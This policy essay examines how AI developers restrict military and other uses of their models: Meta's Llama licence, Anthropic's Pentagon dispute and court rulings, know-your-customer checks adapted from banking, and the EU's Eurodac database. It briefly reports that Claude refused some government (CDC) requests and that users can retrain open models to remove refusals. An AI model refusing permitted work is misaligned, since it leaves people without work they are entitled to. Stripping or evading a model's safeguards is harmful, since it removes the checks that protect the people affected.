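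The licence for Meta's open-weight Llama models forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US defence and national security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, but kept the ban in the licence for everyone else.

Google had restricted itself rather than its customers. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated "internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 it dropped both pledges and promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google made the change openly, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. But no customer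 or court could have held Google to the old pledges.

Anthropic loosened its terms one contract at a time. In June 2024 it said that selected government agencies could use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence, but that its bans on weapons and "malicious cyber operations" still applied. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon also permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, according to Judge Rita Lin's ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

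OpenAI and Google both replaced a simple ban with rules that require a judgement about harm or proper oversight. Outsiders can check whether a company has sold its model to an army much more easily than whether the army's use was harmful or the oversight appropriate. This makes the newer rules easier to interpret more loosely without anyone noticing.

### Licences on downloadable models

A few days before Meta made its exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model to answer military questions. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised, but could do little else.

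Shevlane found that a developer cannot monitor a copy of a model running on someone else's machine, so it will not normally learn that a user has broken the licence. The developer has no account to suspend, and the copy keeps working after the licence is terminated. The user can also train the model further to remove its refusals, then pass it to someone who never agreed to any terms. The developer can then only sue, which requires it to identify the user, prove the breach and find a court with power over them. An American company has little prospect of doing this when the user is a Chinese military institute.

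Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's study released the weights of their main models. Some used Responsible AI Licences, which forbid specified uses. No court had yet tested whether developers could enforce those terms, and hardly anyone was responsible for enforcing them. Klyman still expects licences to have some effect, because most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it. A defence contractor would probably want Meta's formal permission, but the Chinese researchers went ahead without it.

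### What Anthropic could see on classified networks

A developer can also be unable to monitor how a closed model is used. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers and supplied through partner companies. For the public version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and makes users agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards only recorded a risk score for each request. They could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

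Anthropic also could not see the Pentagon's requests, or alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Judge Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic knew who its customer was and had a signed agreement, but otherwise had about as much oversight as Meta has over a downloaded copy of Llama.

Anthropic kept some influence over future versions of Claude. It has to train a new model to replace the old one for each improvement, because it cannot update Claude like ordinary software. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new model before using it, but Anthropic decided how to train it.

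Anthropic could have learned of a breach only from a partner, a journalist or the Pentagon itself, so asking questions was almost the only way it had of checking on its limits. When an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor in early 2026 about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, the Pentagon treated the question as a reason for distrust. In Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the later appeal, the operation appears to be the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor appears to be Palantir. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the use, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the question had raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

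### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. These prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would select and attack targets without a human decision.

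Anthropic restricted the use of Claude for autonomous warfare because it did not think the model could yet do this reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI had made things possible that existing law did not anticipate. Michael recalled a December meeting at which Anthropic suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, a military would understandably dislike having to call a supplier during an operation.

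On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of government contracts on security grounds. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

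Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael had emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

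The Treasury, the State Department and others began dropping Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic bore the cost of insisting on a limit. It estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

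The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology. After launching Project Glasswing in April, Anthropic discussed Claude Mythos Preview with senior White House officials. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

### What rivals accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who never raised such concerns. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

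OpenAI's published contract language let the Pentagon use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it had red lines, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, but the contract tied them to existing rules. The weapons clause, for example, applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence in early March saying that nobody would intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

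OpenAI put more weight on how it would deliver the models. They would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards, and security-cleared OpenAI staff would be involved in the work. If this works as described, OpenAI can see and stop more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov, although OpenAI has promised to permit more. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

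Some of the rivals' own staff sided with Anthropic, and a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting it in court.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Lin heard the case under section 3252, a defence procurement law. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in September.

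| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

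In March Lin rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The administration then withdrew its labels and let federal employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). But two weeks later the appeals court declined to pause the other designation, so defence contractors still could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts. The court said judges should not manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

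Lin's August ruling went further, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She relied largely on the government's own statements. In a four-page memo, the only detailed justification, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, but by August the government had retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic lost only its argument that the president had exceeded his own powers and its claims against a few agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

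None of this restored Anthropic's two limits. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, and her March order did not require it to use Claude. Her rulings protected Anthropic's freedom to insist on its terms, but the Pentagon could still avoid those terms by buying from someone else.

### The appeals court on built-in refusals

The majority in Washington read the 2018 act broadly. Under the act, a supply chain risk exists if anyone might sabotage a product, maliciously add a function to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this list describes hostile acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted by Bot Mutiny, and that to "manipulate" something can simply mean to control it skilfully.

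The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. The company trains the model to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. The D.C. Circuit noted that these restrictions had more than once prevented Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not make do with models "trapped in amber". The limited influence Anthropic kept over Claude Gov was therefore enough to count against it.

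The court also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The majority wrote that it is for the president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The reasoning about refusals is the weakest part of the decision. Klyman distinguishes an acceptable use policy, which governs what users may do, from a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model will do. Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing two clauses in a use policy, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov. The refusals came from the model's training. Lin had examined one incident, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and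 Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin had no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result.

The majority had a better point about unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". A commander who relies on software in combat has good reason to care about that, but the worry applies to every large language model, including those of the companies that replaced Anthropic.

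Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress was targeting subversion by deception. In her view, the act did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers.

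If the decision stands, it could affect much more than military contracts, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, any of these developers could be a supply chain risk when it sells to the government. The government has not been consistent about this. Within four months it penalised Anthropic first for restricting its models too much and then for restricting them too little, when it imposed export controls on two of them in June because researchers had got past some safeguards.

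The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which requires an adversary. Their real disagreement was over the First Amendment. Lin thought the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the majority saw a contract dispute.

In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also objects that an American company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the request. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed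 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this prediction on the court's reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force until the full court acts.

### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon's supporters argue that a company should not decide how a democracy fights. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over Anthropic's usage policy. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief on the government's side in the appeal, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Its lawyer Joel Thayer objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping what an AFPI statement called "a private veto over lawful operations".

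This is a good argument for buying from another supplier but a much weaker one for the designation, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. It also overstates how much power Anthropic was claiming by setting limits. The company had set its terms in advance, and Amodei said it had never objected to a particular military operation.

In comments carried by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, the Pentagon's spokesperson also denied any interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two clauses would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the real disagreement was over who gets to decide. But a government's present intentions do not bind a later government, or the same one in a crisis.

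Anthropic's supporters reply that lawfulness is too weak a standard for this technology. Amodei gave the example that American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. That mattered less when officials had to read the records one at a time. A model could combine them into a detailed picture of almost everyone's life, and every step might be lawful. The rules on weapons are also permissive. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean a human decision before each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive on its own.

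A company's terms may be no more stable. Anthropic had already relaxed most of its restrictions for the Pentagon before refusing to give up the last two, and only its own convictions stop it from relaxing those. Its refusal held under very heavy pressure, unlike most of the limits that developers set before 2024. But it bound only Anthropic, and the Pentagon had another supplier by the end of the day.

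Another weakness of a contract that allows all lawful uses is that it permits more whenever the law does. When Sweden let its police direct the collection of data from fibre-optic cables in 2013, a supplier on such terms would have had its product used for a new purpose with no change to the contract. OpenAI said it had guarded against this by writing the surveillance and weapons rules into its agreement as they stood in 2026, so that later changes in the law would not loosen them. The clause is sensible, but it depends on whether OpenAI can tell what the Pentagon is doing with the models, and whether it is willing to object after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

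## Know-your-customer checks, from banks to AI

Anthropic knew who its customer at the Pentagon was, but it could not see how that customer used Claude. Banks have faced a similar problem for decades, because governments expect them to notice when a customer they have identified commits a crime.

### How a bank checks a customer

When someone opens an account at an American bank, the bank collects and verifies details such as their name, address and identification number. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. Otherwise, a criminal could hide behind a shell company, which exists only on paper. A related federal rule counts anyone who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it as a beneficial owner.

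The bank then rates the customer's risk. A bakery with one local owner needs less scrutiny than a firm owned through a chain of offshore companies. Afterwards the bank monitors the account for activity that does not fit the customer. According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a bank must generally file a suspicious-activity report when it finds a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. It must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. Both kinds of report go to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit.

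### From tax evasion to immigration

Know-your-customer checks in American banking began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024), Congress wanted investigators to have the records they needed to enforce criminal, tax and regulatory laws. It had heard that powerful people and companies were using secret foreign accounts to get round American law. Tax enforcement was therefore one of the act's original purposes. The act left most of the details to the Treasury, so later governments could add a great deal to the requirements without violating it.

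At first the act had little effect. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) studies the banks' experience as a model for AI. It notes that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985 and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

The rules later gained new purposes. In the 1980s Congress strengthened them to fight the drug trade and made money laundering a federal crime. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it extended them to terrorist financing, a very different target. Money laundering investigators look for the proceeds of past crimes, while money for a future attack may come from a legal source. The USA PATRIOT Act also imposed customer checks that banks had long resisted but now did not meaningfully oppose. In 2016 FinCEN added the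 duty to identify beneficial owners. Banks now use many of the same procedures to enforce sanctions, for example against Russian oligarchs. Judge and Kashyap call this history a "largely one-way ratchet".

Financial firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious-activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. They filed 4.1 million in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Part of the growth came from extending the duty to report to more kinds of business. Judge and Kashyap could not tell how much of the rest came from better detection and how much from banks filing weak reports to protect themselves.

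Inflation has expanded cash reporting, because the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% each year since 2014. As with Sweden's phone records, the same rule came to reveal much more about ordinary people. FinCEN also added optional questions to the form, including the customer's gender, because investigators said they would be useful. About 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use the answer on gender, but 77% of the forms include it.

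The newest purpose is immigration control. President Trump's executive order *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (White House, 2026), issued in May, directed the Treasury to ensure that banks could ask about immigration status and permission to work when other signs of risk justified it. Banks had lobbied for months against having to collect customers' citizenship data, which they said would be expensive, and Boston 25 News reported that they appeared to have succeeded. FinCEN proposed a rule on 17 November. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), it would confirm that banks may ask these questions and stop them from accepting a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number when they identify a company's owners. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

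The administration can argue that this fits the original purpose, since the order links unauthorised work to payroll tax evasion and labour trafficking. But the order also cites the risk that deported borrowers will stop repaying their loans, which has nothing to do with money laundering. Presenting the questions as ones banks may already ask also makes the change look smaller than it is, much as Swedish governments played down changes to surveillance. WilmerHale warns banks that Congress or a future administration may investigate whether they passed on information to help immigration enforcement.

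### What the checks catch and what they cost

Investigators use the reports heavily, but mostly in cases that began some other way. In FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 88.6% of the criminal investigations the tax authority opened had at least one report linked to the main suspect, but only 11.7% started from a report. GAO found that agencies had used FinCEN's own search system to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

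Judge and Kashyap cite two very low estimates of the share of criminal money that the system catches, 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol. Both are rough, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, and neither includes the crimes that the checks deterred.

In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested know-your-customer checks directly. They set up shell companies and sent thousands of emails asking for accounts at all the world's internationally connected banks. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The banks hardly distinguished between them, either in offering their services or in asking who the owners were. Offering more money also made little difference, so greed does not explain the result. The researchers think banks may simply follow set routines. The experiment tested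 only how banks respond to new customers, so banks may do better at monitoring existing accounts.

GAO estimated that 11 banks each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on compliance in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Verifying customers' identities accounted for 29% of compliance costs on average, more than any other task.

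As their programmes grow, AI companies could fall into similar routines. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest cyber tier within two days, which leaves little time to investigate an applicant who has prepared a convincing story.

### Extending the checks to cloud computing

Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers run know-your-customer checks. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips by renting them over the internet. Unlike an exporter, which cannot take back a chip, a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time.

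Under the proposal, the government would require checks on any customer using about as much computing power as it took to train a model like GPT-4. In 2023 this would have affected only a handful of projects. The provider would identify the customer's owners and senior staff, including their nationalities and home addresses, and ask what the computing power was for. It would then look for use that did not match the stated purpose, such as training a new model when the customer had said it would only run an existing one. It would report to the government any customers who fitted a high-risk profile.

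Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers would struggle to verify a customer's purpose. Some cloud services prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data, and heavy use of computing power can mean either training a model or running one. They suggest looking at how many hours the chips run and how they are connected, which providers already know. A customer could still split a large project among several providers, just as criminals divide cash deposits to stay below $10,000. The proposal also applies only to the development of large models, so it would not catch someone who misused an account on a finished one.

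The proposal describes the know-your-customer scheme as a flexible foundation that the government could later use to enforce other rules, such as safety standards for developers. The government would then not need to build a new system for each rule, but the check would be open to new purposes from the start.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* explains that the companies would also have to report certain training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. According to the National Law Review, the department could restrict access for particular foreigners or countries. James Andrew Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies,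 expected China to find a way round the rule, but said in Nover's *Banking rules are coming to AI* that it "buys us a few years".

### Is anyone required to check AI users?

The Commerce Department's proposed rule appears not to have become binding. The AGORA database of AI policies lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. But the entry relies on a copy of the rule from March 2025, so the rule's status may have changed by late 2026.

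The nearest binding American check concerns chips. A January 2025 rule introduced a "Know Your Customer" vetting form for the advanced chip industry, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*. It covers companies that design and make chips, not people who use AI models.

A broader export rule from the same month, the AI Diffusion Rule, was partly meant to limit China's access to computing power in foreign data centres. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that once the rule was formally rescinded, no American export control would restrict cloud computing. A year later GAO examined the announcement, and the law firm Pillsbury reads GAO's decision to mean that the rule is still legally in effect. If so, the rule resembles the Bank Secrecy Act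 before 1985, when the duty existed but nobody enforced it.

None of these rules requires OpenAI or Anthropic to verify the users of a finished model. Other countries may have stricter laws, but in the United States their vetting programmes are largely voluntary. A bank that stops checking its customers risks a large fine. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties for breaches of the banking rules. An AI company could relax its checks without breaking any of the rules described here, although Anthropic would have to consider the security commitments it made to the Commerce Department in June.

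### When a verified user's purpose changes

A user can pass a customer check with genuine documents and later break a use restriction, because the check only establishes who they are.

Suppose a penetration tester at a small security firm passes OpenAI's identity check and spends six months finding flaws in clients' systems with their permission. One client then ends its contract without paying, and the tester decides to steal its customer database. Everything OpenAI verified is still true, since the tester has the same passport and employer and is still the person using the hardware key. The tester's requests to the model may also look the same as last month's, when the tester had permission to attack that server.

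Repeating the identity check would not help. OpenAI would need to know that the client had withdrawn its permission, for example by requiring a separate authorisation for each target and having it expire with the contract. Monitoring might catch the tester if the requests changed, say from proving that a flaw exists to copying thousands of customer records. A bank has an advantage because it handles the money and can see where it goes, whereas an AI developer cannot see what the user does with an answer.

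The identity check still has some value in this case. The police could trace the account to a named person, and that might deter a tester with a career to lose. It would do less to deter someone who expected to be out of reach in another country.

### What happens to the identity data

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations well before its cyber programme. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* dates the announcement to April 2025 and says the process, called organisation verification, relied on a government-issued identity document. It is unclear whether OpenAI, its identity-checking vendors or a government has used the documents for anything else.

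Much more is known about bank data. In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could search FinCEN's database. Government users made nearly 64 million searches, over 61 million of them by federal agencies that had built the data into their own systems. GAO reported that, as of March 2023, nine agencies had agreements to download the data this way, which let them combine it with their other records. Much like Meta with Llama, FinCEN does not track what users do with their copies. It relies on the agencies to keep logs.

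Confidential data can also leak. In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 FinCEN documents, mostly suspicious-activity reports. A similar leak from an AI company could expose who has access to its most dangerous models, and criminals could then target those people's accounts.

Some applicants' details probably already reach the government, since Anthropic reviews every application for its highest cyber tier together with officials. But AI companies can limit how much personal data is available for reuse. They could delete a passport image after checking it and keep only the name and the result, which would usually be enough to trace a user after a crime. Banks have less freedom because the law requires them to keep records. Egan and Heim's proposal would also require cloud companies to keep records. A binding duty modelled on banking could therefore make the checks harder to abandon, but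 also leave more personal data for other agencies to use.

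## Eurodac: asylum fingerprints opened to the police

Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, began operating in 2003 with the sole purpose of helping officials decide which country should handle an asylum claim. Police have been able to search it since 2015, and a law that applies from June 2026 gives it ten purposes.

### One purpose and no names

Under the Dublin Convention of 1990, one European country is responsible for each asylum claim. To work out which, officials need to know whether an applicant has already claimed asylum elsewhere or entered another country first. Many applicants have no papers, so officials use fingerprints. If someone applies in Italy and later in Germany, the German authorities send the fingerprints to Eurodac, which compares them with those from other countries and reports the match.

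*Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) allowed the use of Eurodac only for this purpose. Countries had to fingerprint every asylum applicant aged 14 or over, as well as anyone of that age whom they caught crossing an external border irregularly and did not turn back.

An applicant's record in Eurodac had only eight items, including the fingerprints, the person's sex, the place and date of the claim and a reference number. It had no name, nationality or date of birth, so officials who found a match had to work with the country that had taken the fingerprints to identify the person.

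Eurodac kept applicants' records for ten years and border crossers' records for two, and deleted them early if the person became an EU citizen. Officials could also check the fingerprints of someone they found living in a country illegally, but Eurodac had to erase those prints straight after the search. Once a country recognised someone as a refugee, Eurodac blocked the record, so searches returned no match. The Council planned to decide after five years whether to unblock or delete these records.

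Only authorities named by their country could use the system, and they could not browse other countries' records. Eurodac logged the purpose of each operation and the people responsible. Countries had to penalise misuse but chose the penalties themselves.

The regulation also left a large gap in the purpose limit by letting each country put the fingerprints it took for Eurodac into its own national databases, under its own laws. Depending on national law, police might already have been able to search their own country's copies, though not those of other countries.

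### Police access from 2015

Pressure for police access began as early as 2004, when EU leaders called for better access to existing databases. In November 2005 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, argued that security authorities could search Eurodac when they had good reason to suspect that a terrorist or serious criminal had applied for asylum.

The European Parliament and the Council gave police access to Eurodac's asylum fingerprints in *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013), which applied from 20 July 2015. They argued that police needed the fullest possible information to fight terrorism and serious crime, and that a fingerprint might be the only evidence at a crime scene. They admitted that police access was "a change of the original purpose of Eurodac" and interfered with the right to private life.

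To limit that interference, they set conditions for each search:

1. Investigators first had to search their national fingerprint databases, those of other EU countries and, where the rules allowed, the EU's visa database. They could turn to Eurodac only if none of these identified the person. They could skip other countries' databases if they had reasonable grounds to think a search there would fail.
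2. The case had to involve terrorism or another listed serious crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years.
3. The search had to concern a specific case, and investigators needed reasonable grounds to believe it would substantially help. They could not run large batches of fingerprints through the system to see what came up.
4. Investigators had to send a request with reasons to a "verifying authority", which checked the conditions before forwarding it.

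Europol, the EU's police agency, could also search under similar conditions, but agencies that dealt only with national security intelligence could not. Once a person had received protection, police could search that person's records only for the next three years. After that, Eurodac automatically blocked the records, and searches returned no match.

The verifying authority authorised searches in advance, but it was not very independent. It had to be a crime-fighting body, and it could belong to the same organisation as the investigators as long as it took no instructions from them. Anthropic's rule for in-house security testers has a similar weakness. In an emergency, the authority could let a search go ahead and check it afterwards. If the search proved unjustified, the police had to erase the information they had obtained from it.

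The 2013 regulation also tightened one limit, cutting the storage period for border crossers from two years to 18 months.

### Did the conditions keep police searches rare?

The number of searches comes from eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*. eu-LISA is the EU agency that runs the database.

| Year | National police searches | Europol searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from July) | 95 | 0 | 95 |
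| 2016 | 326 | 0 | 326 |
| 2017 | 550 | 114 | 664 |
| 2018 | 296 | 10 | 306 |
| 2019 | 449 | 0 | 449 |
| 2020 | 206 | 2 | 208 |
| 2021 | 446 | 20 | 466 |
| 2022 | 1,491 | 53 | 1,544 |
| 2023 | 1,592 | 517 | 2,109 |
| 2024 | 858 | 1,129 | 1,987 |
| 2025 | 362 | 741 | 1,103 |

Eurodac held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints at the end of 2025, and police and Europol searches made up less than 0.1% of that year's traffic. About three-quarters of these searches used fingerprints that investigators had found on a surface or object, the use lawmakers had emphasised in 2013. The 362 national searches produced 35 hits, but one search can match several records, so these figures do not give a success rate.

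It is harder to show that the conditions kept the number of searches low. Searches more than tripled between 2021 and 2022 and fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025, although the same conditions applied throughout. Germany and Austria made 323 of the 362 national searches in 2025, while 18 EU countries made none. Police in those 18 countries may have found the procedure too slow or had little use for it.

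eu-LISA's statistics do not settle the question, because they count the searches that reached Eurodac but not the requests that verifying authorities refused. They also leave out any police searches of asylum seekers' fingerprints in national databases. Police had to try those databases first, so they may have identified some people without ever turning to Eurodac.

The automatic block on older records had a more obvious effect. In 2025 it kept police from searching about 1.6 million records of people who had received protection. The system returned no match for these records regardless of the investigators' reasons, so the block did not depend on how strictly a verifying authority read a request.

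### The 2024 expansion

The next expansion followed the migration crisis of 2015, when countries sent Eurodac a record 1.9 million sets of fingerprints. That year the Commission proposed exploring the use of facial recognition in Eurodac, and national governments backed its plan to explore using the data to return people with no right to stay. The European Parliament and the Council made both ideas law in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024).

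| | 2000 regulation | 2013 regulation | 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | 2003 | July 2015 | June 2026 |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Purposes | Deciding which country handles an asylum claim | The same, plus police searches | Ten, including migration control, visa checks and statistics |
| Data on an asylum applicant | Fingerprints, sex, place and date of claim, reference number, and dates and details of data transfers | Similar, plus the operator's ID and, where relevant, dates of arrival, departure or removal | Also a facial image, names, nationality, date and place of birth, and identity documents, with a scan if available |
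| Storage for asylum applicants | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Storage for irregular border crossers | 2 years | 18 months | 5 years |
| Storage for people found staying illegally | None after the search | None after the search | 5 years |
| Records of recognised refugees | Blocked for all searches, pending a review | Open to police for 3 years after the grant of protection | Open to police until deletion |
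| Who can search | Authorities that each country names for asylum cases | Also police and Europol | Also visa and travel-authorisation officials |

Eurodac now also covers people brought ashore after sea rescues and refugees resettled from abroad. From 2029 it will also cover people with temporary protection, a status the EU can grant in a mass emergency. It will not cover the Ukrainians who received that status under the EU's 2022 decision.

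Lawmakers said the lower age limit was needed to identify children, reunite families and trace missing children. Officials may not use force to take a child's fingerprints, but they may use "a proportionate degree of coercion" as a last resort where national or EU law allows it. Police who want to use the data against a child under 14 need additional grounds for suspecting that child of a serious crime.

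Where relevant, a record also includes the fact that a country has rejected the person's claim, that the person has received help to return home, or that the person could threaten internal security. Officials may add the security warning only if the person is violent or illegally armed, or if there are clear indications that the person is involved in terrorism or another listed crime.

The change in purpose is greatest for deportation. In 2013 lawmakers barred countries from passing Eurodac data to governments outside the asylum system, to protect people from the states they had fled. The 2024 regulation lets a country share personal data with such a government in individual cases, under strict conditions, to identify someone for return. The country that first recorded the data must agree, and nobody may reveal that the person applied for asylum. The receiving government may well guess this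 anyway, because a European immigration authority has sent it a former resident's details.

### Looser conditions for police

Lawmakers also relaxed the conditions for police searches:

- Police still have to check other fingerprint databases first, but they may now search Eurodac even if they find a match elsewhere. Lawmakers wanted to help them catch suspects who use several identities.
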